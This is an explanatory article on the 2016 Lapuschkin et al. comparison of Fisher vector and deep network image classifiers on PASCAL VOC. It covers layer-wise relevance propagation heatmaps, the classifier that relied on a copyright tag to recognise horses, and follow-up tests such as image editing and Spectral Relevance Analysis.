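# Grégoire Montavon and the 2016 comparison of Fisher vector and deep network classifiers

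## The two classifiers, the benchmark and the method of explanation

In 2016 five researchers reported that a Fisher vector image classifier with a good score for recognising horses relied largely on a copyright tag in the corner of some of the horse photographs. They found that a deep neural network with almost the same score relied on the horses themselves.

*Analyzing Classifiers*, a paper by Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues for the computer vision conference CVPR, compares how two kinds of classifier reach their decisions. The first, a Fisher vector (FV) classifier, condenses the many small patches of a photograph into one long vector of statistics and scores that vector with a linear model. The second, a deep neural network (DNN), passes the image through many layers and learns its own features from examples. The paper focuses mainly on context, meaning everything in an image outside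 the object that the label names. Researchers had speculated for years about how much classifiers rely on context, for instance on the blue sky around an aeroplane. To find out, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's score among the pixels of the image.

### Authorship

The authors were, in order, Sebastian Lapuschkin, Alexander Binder, Grégoire Montavon, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek. Lapuschkin had previously published as Sebastian Bach, and the preprint of *Analyzing Classifiers* came out under that name (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015). The publication list at Fraunhofer HHI, a Berlin research institute, has the older papers under Bach and the conference paper under Lapuschkin.

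Montavon, then at the Technical University of Berlin, was the third of the five authors. They did not state who did what, and there is no basis for crediting the horse finding to Montavon alone. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which introduced LRP, does include a contributions statement. It lists all six authors under the design of the experiments and the writing, but only Bach, Binder and Montavon under the running of the experiments. In 2025, Fraunhofer HHI credited LRP to a team under Müller and Samek in *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*.

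Montavon has been a professor at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, since April 1, 2025. BIFOLD, the Berlin machine learning institute that shares the post, announced both the appointment and a new research group on explainable machine learning in medicine. BIFOLD's profile page, *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon*, lists the same position and a 2013 doctorate from the Technical University.

### PASCAL VOC and average precision

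PASCAL VOC is a public benchmark of photographs labeled with 20 object classes, including horse, boat, sheep, chair and person. A photograph can have several labels, such as horse and person when it shows someone riding. Annotators also drew a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object. The authors tested both classifiers on the 2007 edition, which has 9,963 photographs divided between training and testing.

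The benchmark's score is average precision (AP). To calculate the AP for horses, one ranks all the test photographs from highest to lowest by the classifier's horse score. At each photograph that contains a horse, one calculates the precision, which is the fraction of photographs so far that contain a horse. In its basic form, AP is the mean of those precisions. If a test had three horse photographs and the classifier ranked them first, second and fifth, the precisions would be 1, 1 and 3/5, and AP would be about 87%. The mean of AP over all 20 classes is mAP.

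Some of the scores that Lapuschkin and colleagues reported, in percent:

| Class | FV classifier | DNN |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 |
| Chair | 51.92 | 51.04 |
| All 20 (mAP) | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The conference paper actually prints the FV classifier's mAP as 55.99, which must be a slip, because its own 20 class scores average 59.99. That is also the figure in the preprint and in a later paper by much the same group, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. (The DNN's class scores average 71.76, slightly below the printed 72.12.)

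The DNN's AP is almost 35 points higher for birds but little more than one point higher for horses, so AP alone gave hardly any reason to prefer the DNN for classifying horses. AP depends only on the order in which a classifier ranks the photographs, not on what in the photographs produced that order.

### The Fisher vector classifier

The FV classifier was built with a public toolkit and followed a standard design from before the rise of deep networks. The toolkit's makers had reached an mAP of 61.69% with it, so this classifier's 59.99% is normal for the type. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the steps in full in their 2019 appendix.

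The program first scales each photograph so that no side is longer than 480 pixels, and converts it to grey. It then lays a fine grid over the image and computes a SIFT descriptor, a list of 128 numbers that describes the small patch around each grid point, repeating this at four patch sizes. To compute a descriptor, it divides the patch into 4 × 4 cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in every cell. This is called "dense" SIFT because the descriptors cover the whole grid instead of a few striking points. A test photograph yields about 69,000 descriptors on average. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most, then shortens each descriptor from 128 numbers to 80.

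Next comes a vocabulary of typical patches. The authors fitted a Gaussian mixture model to descriptors from the training photographs, which amounts to describing them all as a blend of 256 bell-shaped clouds in 80-dimensional space. Cloud $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$ (how common it is), a mean $\mu_k$ (its centre) and a spread $\sigma_k$. For a descriptor $l$, the model gives a soft assignment $\gamma_k(l)$, the degree to which $l$ belongs to cloud $k$. The program then computes three kinds of statistic for each descriptor and cloud:

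$$\Psi_{\pi_k}(l)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\big(\gamma_k(l)-\pi_k\big)$$

$$\Psi_{\mu_k}(l)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\,\gamma_k(l)\,\frac{l-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

$$\Psi_{\sigma_k}(l)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\,\gamma_k(l)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{(l-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}-1\right)$$

The zeroth-order statistic is a single number that indicates whether the descriptor belongs to the cloud more than an average descriptor would. The first-order statistic measures how far the descriptor lies from the cloud's centre, and in which direction. The second-order statistic compares its squared distance from the centre with the cloud's usual spread. The first- and second-order statistics each have one entry for each of the $D = 80$ dimensions, so each cloud contributes $1 + 2D$ numbers, and $K$ clouds contribute $(1+2D)K$. With $K = 256$, that is 161 × 256 = 41,216.

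Averaging these numbers over all descriptors gives one vector for the image but loses the position of each patch. To keep some of that information, the program repeats the averaging for eight areas: the whole image, three strips and four quarters. Joining the eight vectors gives 329,728 numbers per photograph. The bottom left quarter has its own 41,216 entries, so a small mark that often appears in that corner can show up in those entries without being averaged with the rest of the picture.

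The program then normalises the vector in two steps. It replaces every entry with the square root of its absolute value, keeping the sign, which reduces the dominance of a few large entries, and then rescales the whole vector to length one. Each class has its own linear support vector machine, which multiplies every entry by a learned weight and adds up the results and a constant. For the horse class, the image is classified as "horse" if the total is positive and "no horse" if it is negative. This calculation is easy to follow, but a weight on, say, entry 212,407 means nothing to a person, and the steps that lead from pixels to that entry are far from linear.

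### The deep neural network

The DNN started from a network in Caffe, an open-source deep learning package, that had already been trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, into 1,000 categories. The authors replaced its 1,000 outputs with 20 and trained it further on PASCAL VOC. They scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longest side, padded it to a square by repeating the border pixels, and cut five crops of 227 × 227 pixels from the corners and the centre. Adding mirror images gave ten training pictures per photograph, 115,300 in total. They did not use the bounding boxes because they wanted the network to be free to learn from context.

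The two classifiers differ in more than depth. The FV classifier works on larger images, in greyscale. The DNN was pretrained on ImageNet, and its PASCAL VOC training photographs came from the 2012 edition, while the FV classifier's came from the 2007 edition. If copyright tags appear with horses more often in one set than in the other, the classifiers had unequal chances to learn to use the tags to recognise horses, whatever their architecture.

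### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes a trained classifier and one image, and works backwards from the classifier's score. At each step of the classifier, from last to first, it splits the score among that step's inputs, until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. A heatmap shows the relevance of all the pixels. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. Older methods based on gradients instead measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly.

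The governing idea is conservation. If $R_i^{(k)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $k$, then

$$\sum_i R_i^{(k)}=\sum_j R_j^{(k+1)},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \sum_p R_p^{(1)}=f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the score and $p$ runs over the pixels. No relevance appears or disappears on the way down, at least in the ideal case.

When Bach and colleagues introduced LRP, they pointed out that conservation alone does not determine how to split a neuron's relevance among its inputs. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 4 might have three inputs that contribute 3, 2 and −1, which also sum to 4. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs, gives 2, 1.33 and 0.67. The total is right, but the third input now counts as evidence in the neuron's favour even though its contribution was negative. LRP therefore also needs a rule for splitting, and there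 is more than one.

Write $z_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$ (the input's value times its weight) and $z_j$ for the sum of those contributions. The epsilon rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, each input gets its proportional share of the relevance, sign included. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps these shares from becoming very large when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. If the three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −4.99, their sum would be 0.01, and a relevance of 4 would split into 1,200, 800 and −1,996. Those shares still add up to 4, but they would dominate the heatmap. Setting $\epsilon = 1$ reduces them to about 11.9, 7.9 and −19.8. However, the stabiliser absorbs relevance, in this case nearly all of it, so conservation no longer holds exactly.

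The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,p_{ij}-\beta\,n_{ij}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1 .$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is input $i$'s share of the positive contributions to neuron $j$: its own contribution divided by the sum of all the positive ones, or zero if its contribution is negative. Its share of the negative contributions, $n_{ij}$, works the same way. (The 2015 paper has a plus sign between the two terms and $\alpha+\beta=1$; its $\beta=-1$ is the $\beta=1$ of the later notation.) For the neuron with contributions 3, 2 and −1 and relevance 4, the rules give:

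| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon=0$ | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| $\epsilon=1$ | 2.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| $\alpha=2,\ \beta=1$ | 4.8 | 3.2 | −4 | 4 |

The stabiliser removes 0.8 of the relevance but doesn't change the proportions within this neuron. It does change the proportions across a whole layer, because it dampens neurons with small sums more than neurons with large ones. The alpha-beta rule preserves all the relevance, but wherever a neuron has inputs of both signs, the positive shares always add up to twice its relevance and the negative shares to minus its relevance. The third input gets −4 despite its small contribution because it is the only negative one.

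A heatmap therefore depends on the choice of rule as well as on the classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues used $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ throughout the DNN, and the epsilon rule for the central step of the FV classifier. Their 2016 paper was the first to extend LRP to the FV classifier. All of these rules divide up a score that the classifier has already computed, without testing what the score would have been if a given patch of the image were missing.

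### The horse Clever Hans

What the FV classifier did is usually named after a real horse, Clever Hans. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, showed audiences the horse, which seemed to read, count and calculate, tapping out its answers with a hoof. Toohey (2026), in *The math-solving horse who fooled scientists still haunts AI research*, recounts that a commission of 13, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that explained the horse's behavior, which a scientific commission had delegated to him, according to Skeptical Inquirer (2013).

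Pfungst asked the same kind of question under two conditions, one where the questioner knew the answer and one where nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. They then repeated the problem with the numbers known. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reported 3 correct answers out of 31 when nobody knew the sum and 29 out of 31 when the questioners did. When the horse read numerals from cards, it got 8% right in 49 tests where nobody knew the number and 98% right in 42 tests where the questioner did.

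That showed that Hans needed something from the people around it, but not what it needed. Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and found that it answered correctly in 6% of the tests where it could not see the questioner and in 89% of those where it could. (The 6% figure comes from the blinder tests, though Toohey also applies it to questioners who did not know the answer.) Pfungst then watched von Osten and found that questioners were signalling to the horse without knowing it. They leaned forward very slightly after posing a problem, and Hans started tapping. When the taps reached the right number, their heads jerked up a little, and Hans stopped.

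A Clever Hans strategy gets right answers from a cue that happens to accompany the target in the data but may not do so elsewhere. Repeating the ordinary tests would not have exposed the horse, because it was nearly always right when it could see a questioner who knew the answer. Such tests also fail to expose a classifier that has learned to rely on a copyright tag, as long as the test photographs carry the tag too. Lapuschkin and colleagues named this behaviour after the horse in 2019.

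## What the heatmaps showed

A heatmap can reveal such a cue even to someone who does not know what to look for. To draw one for the FV classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues had to trace its score back first to the 329,728 entries of the image's vector, then to the roughly 69,000 local descriptors used to compute them, and finally to the pixels.

### LRP for Fisher vectors

The first step is simple because the last stage of the classifier is a sum. If $\phi(x)$ is the normalised vector, $w_d$ the learned weight on entry $d$, $b$ the constant and $N$ the number of entries, then the score and the relevance of each entry are

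$$f(x)=b+\sum_{d=1}^{N} w_d\,\phi(x)_d ,\qquad R_d = w_d\,\phi(x)_d+\frac{b}{N}.$$

Each entry keeps its own term and gets an equal share of the constant, so the relevances add up exactly to the score.

The second step divides each entry's relevance among the descriptors. Before normalisation, an entry is an average of contributions from the descriptors in its area of the image. Write $m_d(l)$ for the contribution of descriptor $l$ to entry $d$, which is one of the three kinds of statistic that make up a Fisher vector. The relevance of a descriptor is then

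$$R_l=\sum_d R_d\,\frac{m_d(l)}{s_d+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(s_d)},\qquad s_d=\sum_{l'}m_d(l').$$

This is the epsilon rule, with descriptors in place of neurons. If every contribution to an entry is zero, the descriptors share its relevance equally. The third step spreads each descriptor's relevance evenly over the pixels of its patch, and a pixel's relevance is the total from all the patches that cover it.

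The earlier version of LRP for this family of classifiers assumed that contributions were mostly positive. Fisher vector statistics measure deviations from a typical patch, so they can be positive or negative and can nearly cancel. Suppose two descriptors contribute 5 and −4.9 to an entry whose relevance is 1. The contributions sum to 0.1, so without a stabiliser the descriptors receive relevances of 50 and −49, which would dominate the heatmap.

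Lapuschkin and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 100. In the example, this shrinks the shares to about 0.050 and −0.049, and nearly all the relevance disappears. The loss may be smaller in a real photograph, where the sum runs over tens of thousands of descriptors and can be far larger than 100. The authors acknowledge that the stabiliser breaks conservation, but kept it because it gave the best heatmaps in their tests. They also considered dividing relevance by the absolute size of the contributions, which preserves the total but discards the signs.

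The third step makes the FV heatmaps blurrier than the DNN's, even though the FV classifier works on larger images. The patches are 16 to 40 pixels wide, and the method treats every pixel in a patch alike, whereas the DNN's heatmap has a separate relevance value for each pixel. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, sharpened the FV heatmaps by dividing each descriptor's relevance among the 4 × 4 cells of its patch. For a photograph of a chair, the sharper heatmap showed that the FV classifier mostly used the chair's structure, which had been hard to see in the coarse one.

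### Testing the heatmaps

Some of the FV heatmaps made intuitive sense: wheels were relevant for bicycles, rails for trains and tableware for dining tables. To check the heatmaps more objectively, the authors destroyed parts of an image, starting with the most relevant, and measured how fast the score fell. If the heatmap is right, the score should fall faster than if they destroyed parts at random.

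Changing pixels would have caused trouble. A blurred patch can look like sky, water or cloth, which might count as evidence for an aeroplane, a boat or a person, and random colours create sharp edges that SIFT descriptors pick up. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore replaced the descriptors themselves, drawing each substitute at random from the Gaussian mixture model that describes typical patches. They replaced the 10,000 most relevant descriptors of each image in batches of 100 and recomputed the score after every batch. The measure of quality was the average drop over the $I = 100$ batches:

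$$A=\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\left(f(x)-f(x^{(i)})\right),$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the image's vector after $i$ batches. They did this five times for each of the classifier's 5,774 correct detections, which makes 28,870 runs. Replacing descriptors in order of relevance lowered the score faster than replacing them in random order.

That is good evidence that the relevance values carry information about the score, since the runs cover all 20 classes. But random order is a weak baseline, and an order based on, say, the sharpness of edges might have beaten it too. The authors also used this test to choose between versions of LRP, so it was not an independent check of the version they chose. The test also ranks descriptors, so it does not check the last step, from descriptors to pixels.

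### Sheep, boats and horses

The DNN's AP for sheep is 24 points higher than the FV classifier's. In two photographs of sheep, the FV classifier's relevance lay on the wool, with some on the grass and negative relevance on a human face. The DNN's relevance followed the outline of the animal, with none on the grass or the face. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the DNN did better mainly because it could model a sheep's exact shape, while the FV classifier relied on texture and context.

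This is plausible, but two photographs are little evidence for it. The FV heatmaps are coarse, so relevance from an outline would spread across patches up to 40 pixels wide and could look like relevance for wool. The DNN also received smaller images, in which wool texture is harder to see.

The two classifiers' AP for boats differed by only about six points, but their heatmaps differed more clearly. Most of the FV classifier's relevance lay on the water below the boat, while most of the DNN's lay on the boat. The authors also averaged the heatmaps of many landscape-format boat photographs. The FV average was hottest along the bottom, where the water usually is, and the DNN average was hottest in the middle.

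In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues added more cases. Boats below the horizon received negative relevance from the FV classifier, apparently because they hid the water. So did a person standing in front of the water, although people often appear in boat photographs. For a picture of a shipwreck on land, the FV heatmap showed strong evidence against "boat" and the classifier predicted "aeroplane", while the DNN heatmap still showed evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck. The DNN also used context. It often treated people on board as evidence for a boat, and almost a third of the boat photographs also have the label "person".

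For horses, AP gave almost no warning. In a photograph with a copyright tag in the bottom left corner, the FV classifier's heatmap had almost all its relevance in that corner, and the DNN's had its relevance on the horse. When the authors erased the tag, the FV heatmap changed completely. The average heatmap for the class was also hot in the bottom left corner, so the first photograph was not a fluke. (The averages for boats and horses come from random samples of between 47 and 177 images.)

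According to the 2019 paper, only about a fifth of the horse photographs in the 2007 edition have a copyright tag. A classifier that recognised only the tag could not reach an AP of 80%, because it could not rank the other four fifths above photographs without horses. Many of the untagged horse photographs show riding competitions, and there the FV classifier gave relevance to the hurdles. The tag was the strongest cue in the photographs that had one, but it does not fully explain the score.

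### The outside-inside relevance ratio

To compare all 20 classes, the authors used the bounding boxes. Let $\bar R_{\text{in}}$ be the average relevance of a pixel inside the boxes for a class and $\bar R_{\text{out}}$ the average for a pixel outside them. The outside-inside relevance ratio is

$$\mu=\bar R_{\text{out}}\,/\,\bar R_{\text{in}},$$

computed from positive relevance. At a ratio of 1, an average background pixel is as relevant as an average pixel in the box. The boxes are imperfect guides, since the box around an aeroplane that is taking off at an angle contains a lot of sky.

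These are the ratios that Lapuschkin and colleagues reported for some of the classes, in descending order for the FV classifier:

| Class | FV classifier | DNN |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Potted plant | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Dining table | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Person | 0.30 | 0.39 |
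| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The authors concluded that the FV classifier generally uses more context. Its mean ratio over all 20 classes is 0.43, against 0.30 for the DNN. But boats, aeroplanes and birds account for about three quarters of that difference, and the means over the other 17 classes are 0.36 and 0.33. The DNN has the higher ratio in eight classes: bicycle, bottle, car, chair, dining table, person, sofa and train. Some of these differences are tiny, and a gap of 0.01 is not meaningful because the two sets of ratios come from different LRP rules. Even so, the paper's conclusion that DNNs ignore context is too strong. For example, Bach and colleagues found in their work on heatmap resolution that the DNN treated a chandelier in living rooms as evidence for a chair.

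Horse ranks only eighth for the FV classifier, so nobody would have found the copyright tag by looking for classes with unusually high ratios. This is partly because averaging over pixels and images hides a small cue that appears in a minority of images, although it is obvious in a single heatmap. If the horse's box fills 40% of a photograph and the positive relevance is split equally between the box and a tag outside it, the average relevance is 0.5/0.6 outside the box and 0.5/0.4 inside it. That gives a ratio of 0.67, well below the figure for boats. If four other horse photographs have no tag and a ratio of 0.33, the average of the five is 0.40. The ratio can also miss problems in the DNN. Aeroplanes have the DNN's lowest ratio, 0.09, but the group later found that it partly recognised them by the artificial padding at the edge of the picture.

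In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues conjectured that a high AP may go with a better grasp of the object. The 2016 figures fit this moderately well for the DNN, with a correlation of about −0.57 between AP and the ratio. For the FV classifier the correlation is close to zero, at about −0.06. Leaving out aeroplanes and boats, as the group did for one of its trend lines, changes it to −0.47, but those are the two classes where the FV classifier scored well with the most help from context.

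### Why the classifiers differed

In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues argued mainly that the FV classifier makes up for its lack of depth by using context, including accidental marks. They also thought that the DNN is accurate enough not to need context, and that training a deep network on many classes at once favours natural image features over low-level ones such as copyright text.

They supported this with a comparison on ImageNet, where the Caffe network from which they had built their DNN used much more context than GoogLeNet, which is deeper and more accurate. They cautioned that GoogLeNet also has different kinds of layers, which might matter as much as its depth. A comparison between deep networks also can't establish why a DNN differs from an FV classifier.

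The main comparison can't settle it either, because the DNN was trained on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC and the Fisher vector classifier on a different one. Bach and colleagues describe the DNN as retrained for the 2007 edition, but its 115,300 training pictures, at ten per photograph, make 11,530 photographs, more than the 9,963 in the whole 2007 edition. None of the papers reports how often copyright tags appear on horse photographs in the 2012 edition, although this is crucial to the comparison. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that PASCAL VOC's images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and that the horse images very often had a copyright mark, but it doesn't distinguish between editions.

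The tag was also harder to see in the DNN's images. They were only about half as long as the FV classifier's, so any lettering was smaller. For both the heatmaps and the AP scores, the authors used only the central 227 × 227 pixels, according to the appendix to the preprint by Lapuschkin and colleagues. This crop removes about 6% of a landscape photograph at its left edge, which could cut off part of a tag in the corner.

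A more direct test of the depth explanation is to train a deep network on the 2007 photographs. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, did so with VGG16, a network with 16 layers of weights. To find out how certain a heatmap is, they switched off random neurons to get many slightly different versions of the network and computed an LRP heatmap for each. In a horse photograph with a copyright tag, the tag had high relevance even at the 5th percentile, which means it counted as evidence for "horse" in about 95% of the heatmaps. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar result for horse photographs from the 2007 edition, where the heatmaps highlighted the rider as well as the tag.

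Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, found the tag without using LRP. They trained a deep network to treat ImageNet pictures as normal and PASCAL VOC horse photographs as anomalies. The network's output is a coarse map of where the anomaly lies, so it needs no separate explanation method. In some photographs only the tag in the lower left corner scored high, and in others bars and fences scored higher than the horses.

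These experiments are strong evidence that depth alone does not keep a classifier from relying on the copyright tag. They show less clearly how much the deep networks depended on it, because the VGG16 and anomaly detection results both rest on a few example heatmaps, with no test of what happens when the tag is removed. Müller also co-wrote both 2020 papers, so they are not fully independent of the original group.

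By 2019 the group had moved away from depth as the explanation for the difference, and Lapuschkin and colleagues gave three other reasons. First, the FV classifier has separate entries for each area of the picture, which makes it more likely to rely on whichever area best predicts the label. A tag that often appears in the bottom left is an ideal cue for this design, as is the sky in the two upper quarters of an aeroplane photograph. Second, the 2007 training set is small and not very varied, so accidental regularities are easy to learn. Third, the DNN had already learned about animals from ImageNet, which has categories such as "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse) and "zebra", so fine-tuning mostly had to match existing features to new labels.

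This fits the evidence better than the depth explanation, but the group did not test the three reasons separately. Doing so would require, for example, training a DNN on the 2007 photographs with and without ImageNet, at the same image size as the FV classifier.

Pretraining on ImageNet can introduce the same kind of problem. Some ImageNet pictures of cartons have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) shows that a VGG16 trained on ImageNet uses those characters to predict "carton". According to the same paper, networks are unlikely to learn from the web addresses and dates near the edges of such pictures, because the usual central crop removes them. *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that every ImageNet network it examined was sensitive to the Chinese watermarks, and that this sensitivity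 affected many classes besides cartons. Networks fine-tuned from these models could inherit it, according to the paper.

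## Editing the images and searching the whole dataset

A heatmap describes a score that the classifier has already computed, and it varies with the rule used to divide that score. Editing the photograph tests a suspected cue more directly. One changes only that cue, runs the classifier again and compares the two decisions. If editing a corner of the photograph makes the classifier miss a horse that is still in plain view, that corner mattered to its decision, regardless of which LRP rule is used.

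### Removing and adding the copyright tag

In 2016 Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the copyright tag from a horse photograph and compared the heatmaps before and after, but did not report the new classification scores. From the heatmaps, they inferred that the deep network would still recognise the horse and predicted that the Fisher vector classifier would do considerably worse.

Lapuschkin and colleagues reported the classifiers' decisions on edited images in 2019 in *Nature Communications*, with Montavon as the fourth of six authors. Without the tag, the FV classifier missed the horse, while the DNN's decision barely changed. The FV classifier also stopped recognising a second tagged photograph once the tag was gone. The researchers then placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the FV classifier correctly found no horse. When they added the tag to the same picture, the classifier labelled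 it "horse".

Without the tag, the classifier failed to recognise those particular horses, and adding the tag to an image with no horse could change the classification to "horse". Both results are hard to explain unless the classifier uses the tag as evidence for horses.

However, the authors chose these images as examples. They did not report how many tagged photographs the FV classifier would miss without the tag, or how often adding the tag to other pictures produces a false "horse". The car picture may also have been close to the threshold already, since a meadow is a likely setting for a horse. They also do not describe any control edits, such as erasing a patch of the same size from another corner. Adding different lettering to the car picture would have shown whether the classifier responds to this particular tag or to any small print in a corner.

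The accounts from 2016 and 2019 also differ about the heatmap. According to the 2016 account, removing the tag changes the FV heatmap completely. According to the 2019 account, apparently of the same example, the relevance at the tag vanished and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. Both may be loose descriptions of one picture, since a heatmap with nearly all its relevance in one corner looks very different when that corner goes blank. The rest can't have stayed exactly the same, because the FV classifier rescales the whole vector to length one, so erasing the tag slightly changes even the entries for other parts of the image.

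### The tagged photographs as a group

The tagged fifth of the horse photographs came from a single horse-themed online archive and appeared in both the training and the test images. To find out whether the tag matters beyond a few examples, Lapuschkin and colleagues measured each classifier's recall, the fraction of horse photographs it correctly identifies, separately for test photographs with and without the tag. The FV classifier's recall was considerably higher with the tag, while the DNN's was largely unaffected.

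This comparison covers the whole class, but it can't isolate the tag's effect. Photographs from one archive may also share a style, a typical distance from the horse or a type of background, and any of these could help the FV classifier. The DNN's steady recall is evidence that the tagged photographs aren't easier in general, but they could still be easier for a classifier that works on larger, greyscale images.

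The same analysis shows how such comparisons can mislead. Both classifiers seemed to do better on photographs with hurdles, but the DNN's heatmaps placed relevance on the horse and the rider's knees rather than the hurdle, which indicates that it did not use hurdles as evidence for horses. A horse jumping towards the camera has a tall, narrow bounding box, and the DNN recognised every horse in the group with the tallest boxes. The hurdles probably just accompanied a pose that the DNN recognises well.

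Lapuschkin and colleagues warned that a comparison of groups may measure the effect of another feature that occurs with the intended one, and this warning also applies to the tag. The edited images avoid this problem because each differs from its original only in the tag.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Someone has to suspect the tag before running these tests. Examining thousands of heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups a classifier's heatmaps by similarity. If a classifier relies on the same corner in 50 photographs, their heatmaps will be similar even if the photographs look nothing alike.

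According to their appendix, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed an LRP heatmap for every test photograph of a class and shrank each one to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance within each cell. This made heatmaps of different shapes comparable and sped up the calculation. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 cells gave similar results.

Next, they linked each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, the heatmaps most similar to it. They set the number of neighbours to the logarithm of the number of photographs, which is about six for a class of 300. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmap $i$ is among the nearest neighbours of heatmap $j$ or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. These values form a matrix $W$, and the graph Laplacian is

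$$L=D-W,\qquad D=\mathrm{diag}(d_1,\dots,d_N),\qquad d_i=\sum_j w_{ij},$$

where $N$ is the number of heatmaps and $d_i$ is the number of links that heatmap $i$ has.

The eigenvalues of $L$ indicate how many groups there are. If the heatmaps fall into completely unconnected groups, there is one eigenvalue of zero for each group. Suppose there are four heatmaps, and the only links are between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, which means two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. A weak link of 0.1 between heatmaps 2 and 3 changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one of them is still zero, but the large jump after the second, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. (For PASCAL VOC, the authors used a normalised version of $L$, so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

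A clustering algorithm then groups the heatmaps, and a person looks at each group to work out what its heatmaps have in common. As an optional step, the researchers also drew the heatmaps as points on a plane using t-SNE, a method that places similar ones close together.

For the FV classifier's horse heatmaps, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies:

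- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a copyright tag in a portrait-format photograph
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- detecting a copyright tag in a landscape-format photograph

The tag probably accounts for two groups because the method fits both image formats to the same grid, which changes the tag's shape and position. The horse-and-rider group doesn't fit well with the paper's statement that the FV classifier would probably not detect horses in real-world data. A classifier that uses the horse and rider might do worse on new photographs without failing altogether.

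The same procedure produced only one densely connected group for the photographs themselves, and only one for the DNN's horse heatmaps. Sorting the photographs by appearance would therefore not have revealed the tag, which covers only a small number of pixels.

SpRAy can also help researchers choose which classes to examine first. The second-smallest eigenvalue is low when a class has well-separated groups. For the FV classifier, it was lowest for horses, followed by boats. Horses had ranked only eighth by the outside-inside relevance ratio, and comparing the two classifiers' AP would have pointed to birds, dogs and sheep instead.

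Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction", but this is an overstatement because people had to interpret the groups. They already knew about the copyright tag, so the horse result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known problem. SpRAy probably has more trouble with cues whose position varies between photographs, because it compares heatmaps position by position. Its eigenvalues can also miss a cue with a fixed position. For example, the FV classifier relied on empty sky in the top half of aeroplane photographs, but the t-SNE plot showed this more clearly than the eigenvalues did.

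### The aeroplane border

Using SpRAy, the researchers found a problem with the DNN that they had not known about. The eigenvalues for its aeroplane heatmaps had several unusually large gaps between them, and in one small group the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture.

Those edges were padding added to make the photographs square. In a 4:3 landscape photograph, the padding makes up about 15% of the height of the central crop. For aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the DNN used the padding.

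To test the suspicion, they made the photographs square in other ways and measured the average change in the aeroplane score. For photographs of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the score, including padding with a mirror image of the photograph, which can repeat structures such as clouds. Padding with random noise lowered it most. Padding with sky blue lowered it less than padding with a random plain colour or cropping the photograph to a square did.

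They then repeated this on all the test photographs that had no aeroplane label. Plain padding in a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. The increase was larger for the roughly 3,800 landscape photographs, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait ones, which need it at the sides. This fits the heatmaps, where the top and bottom edges had stood out.

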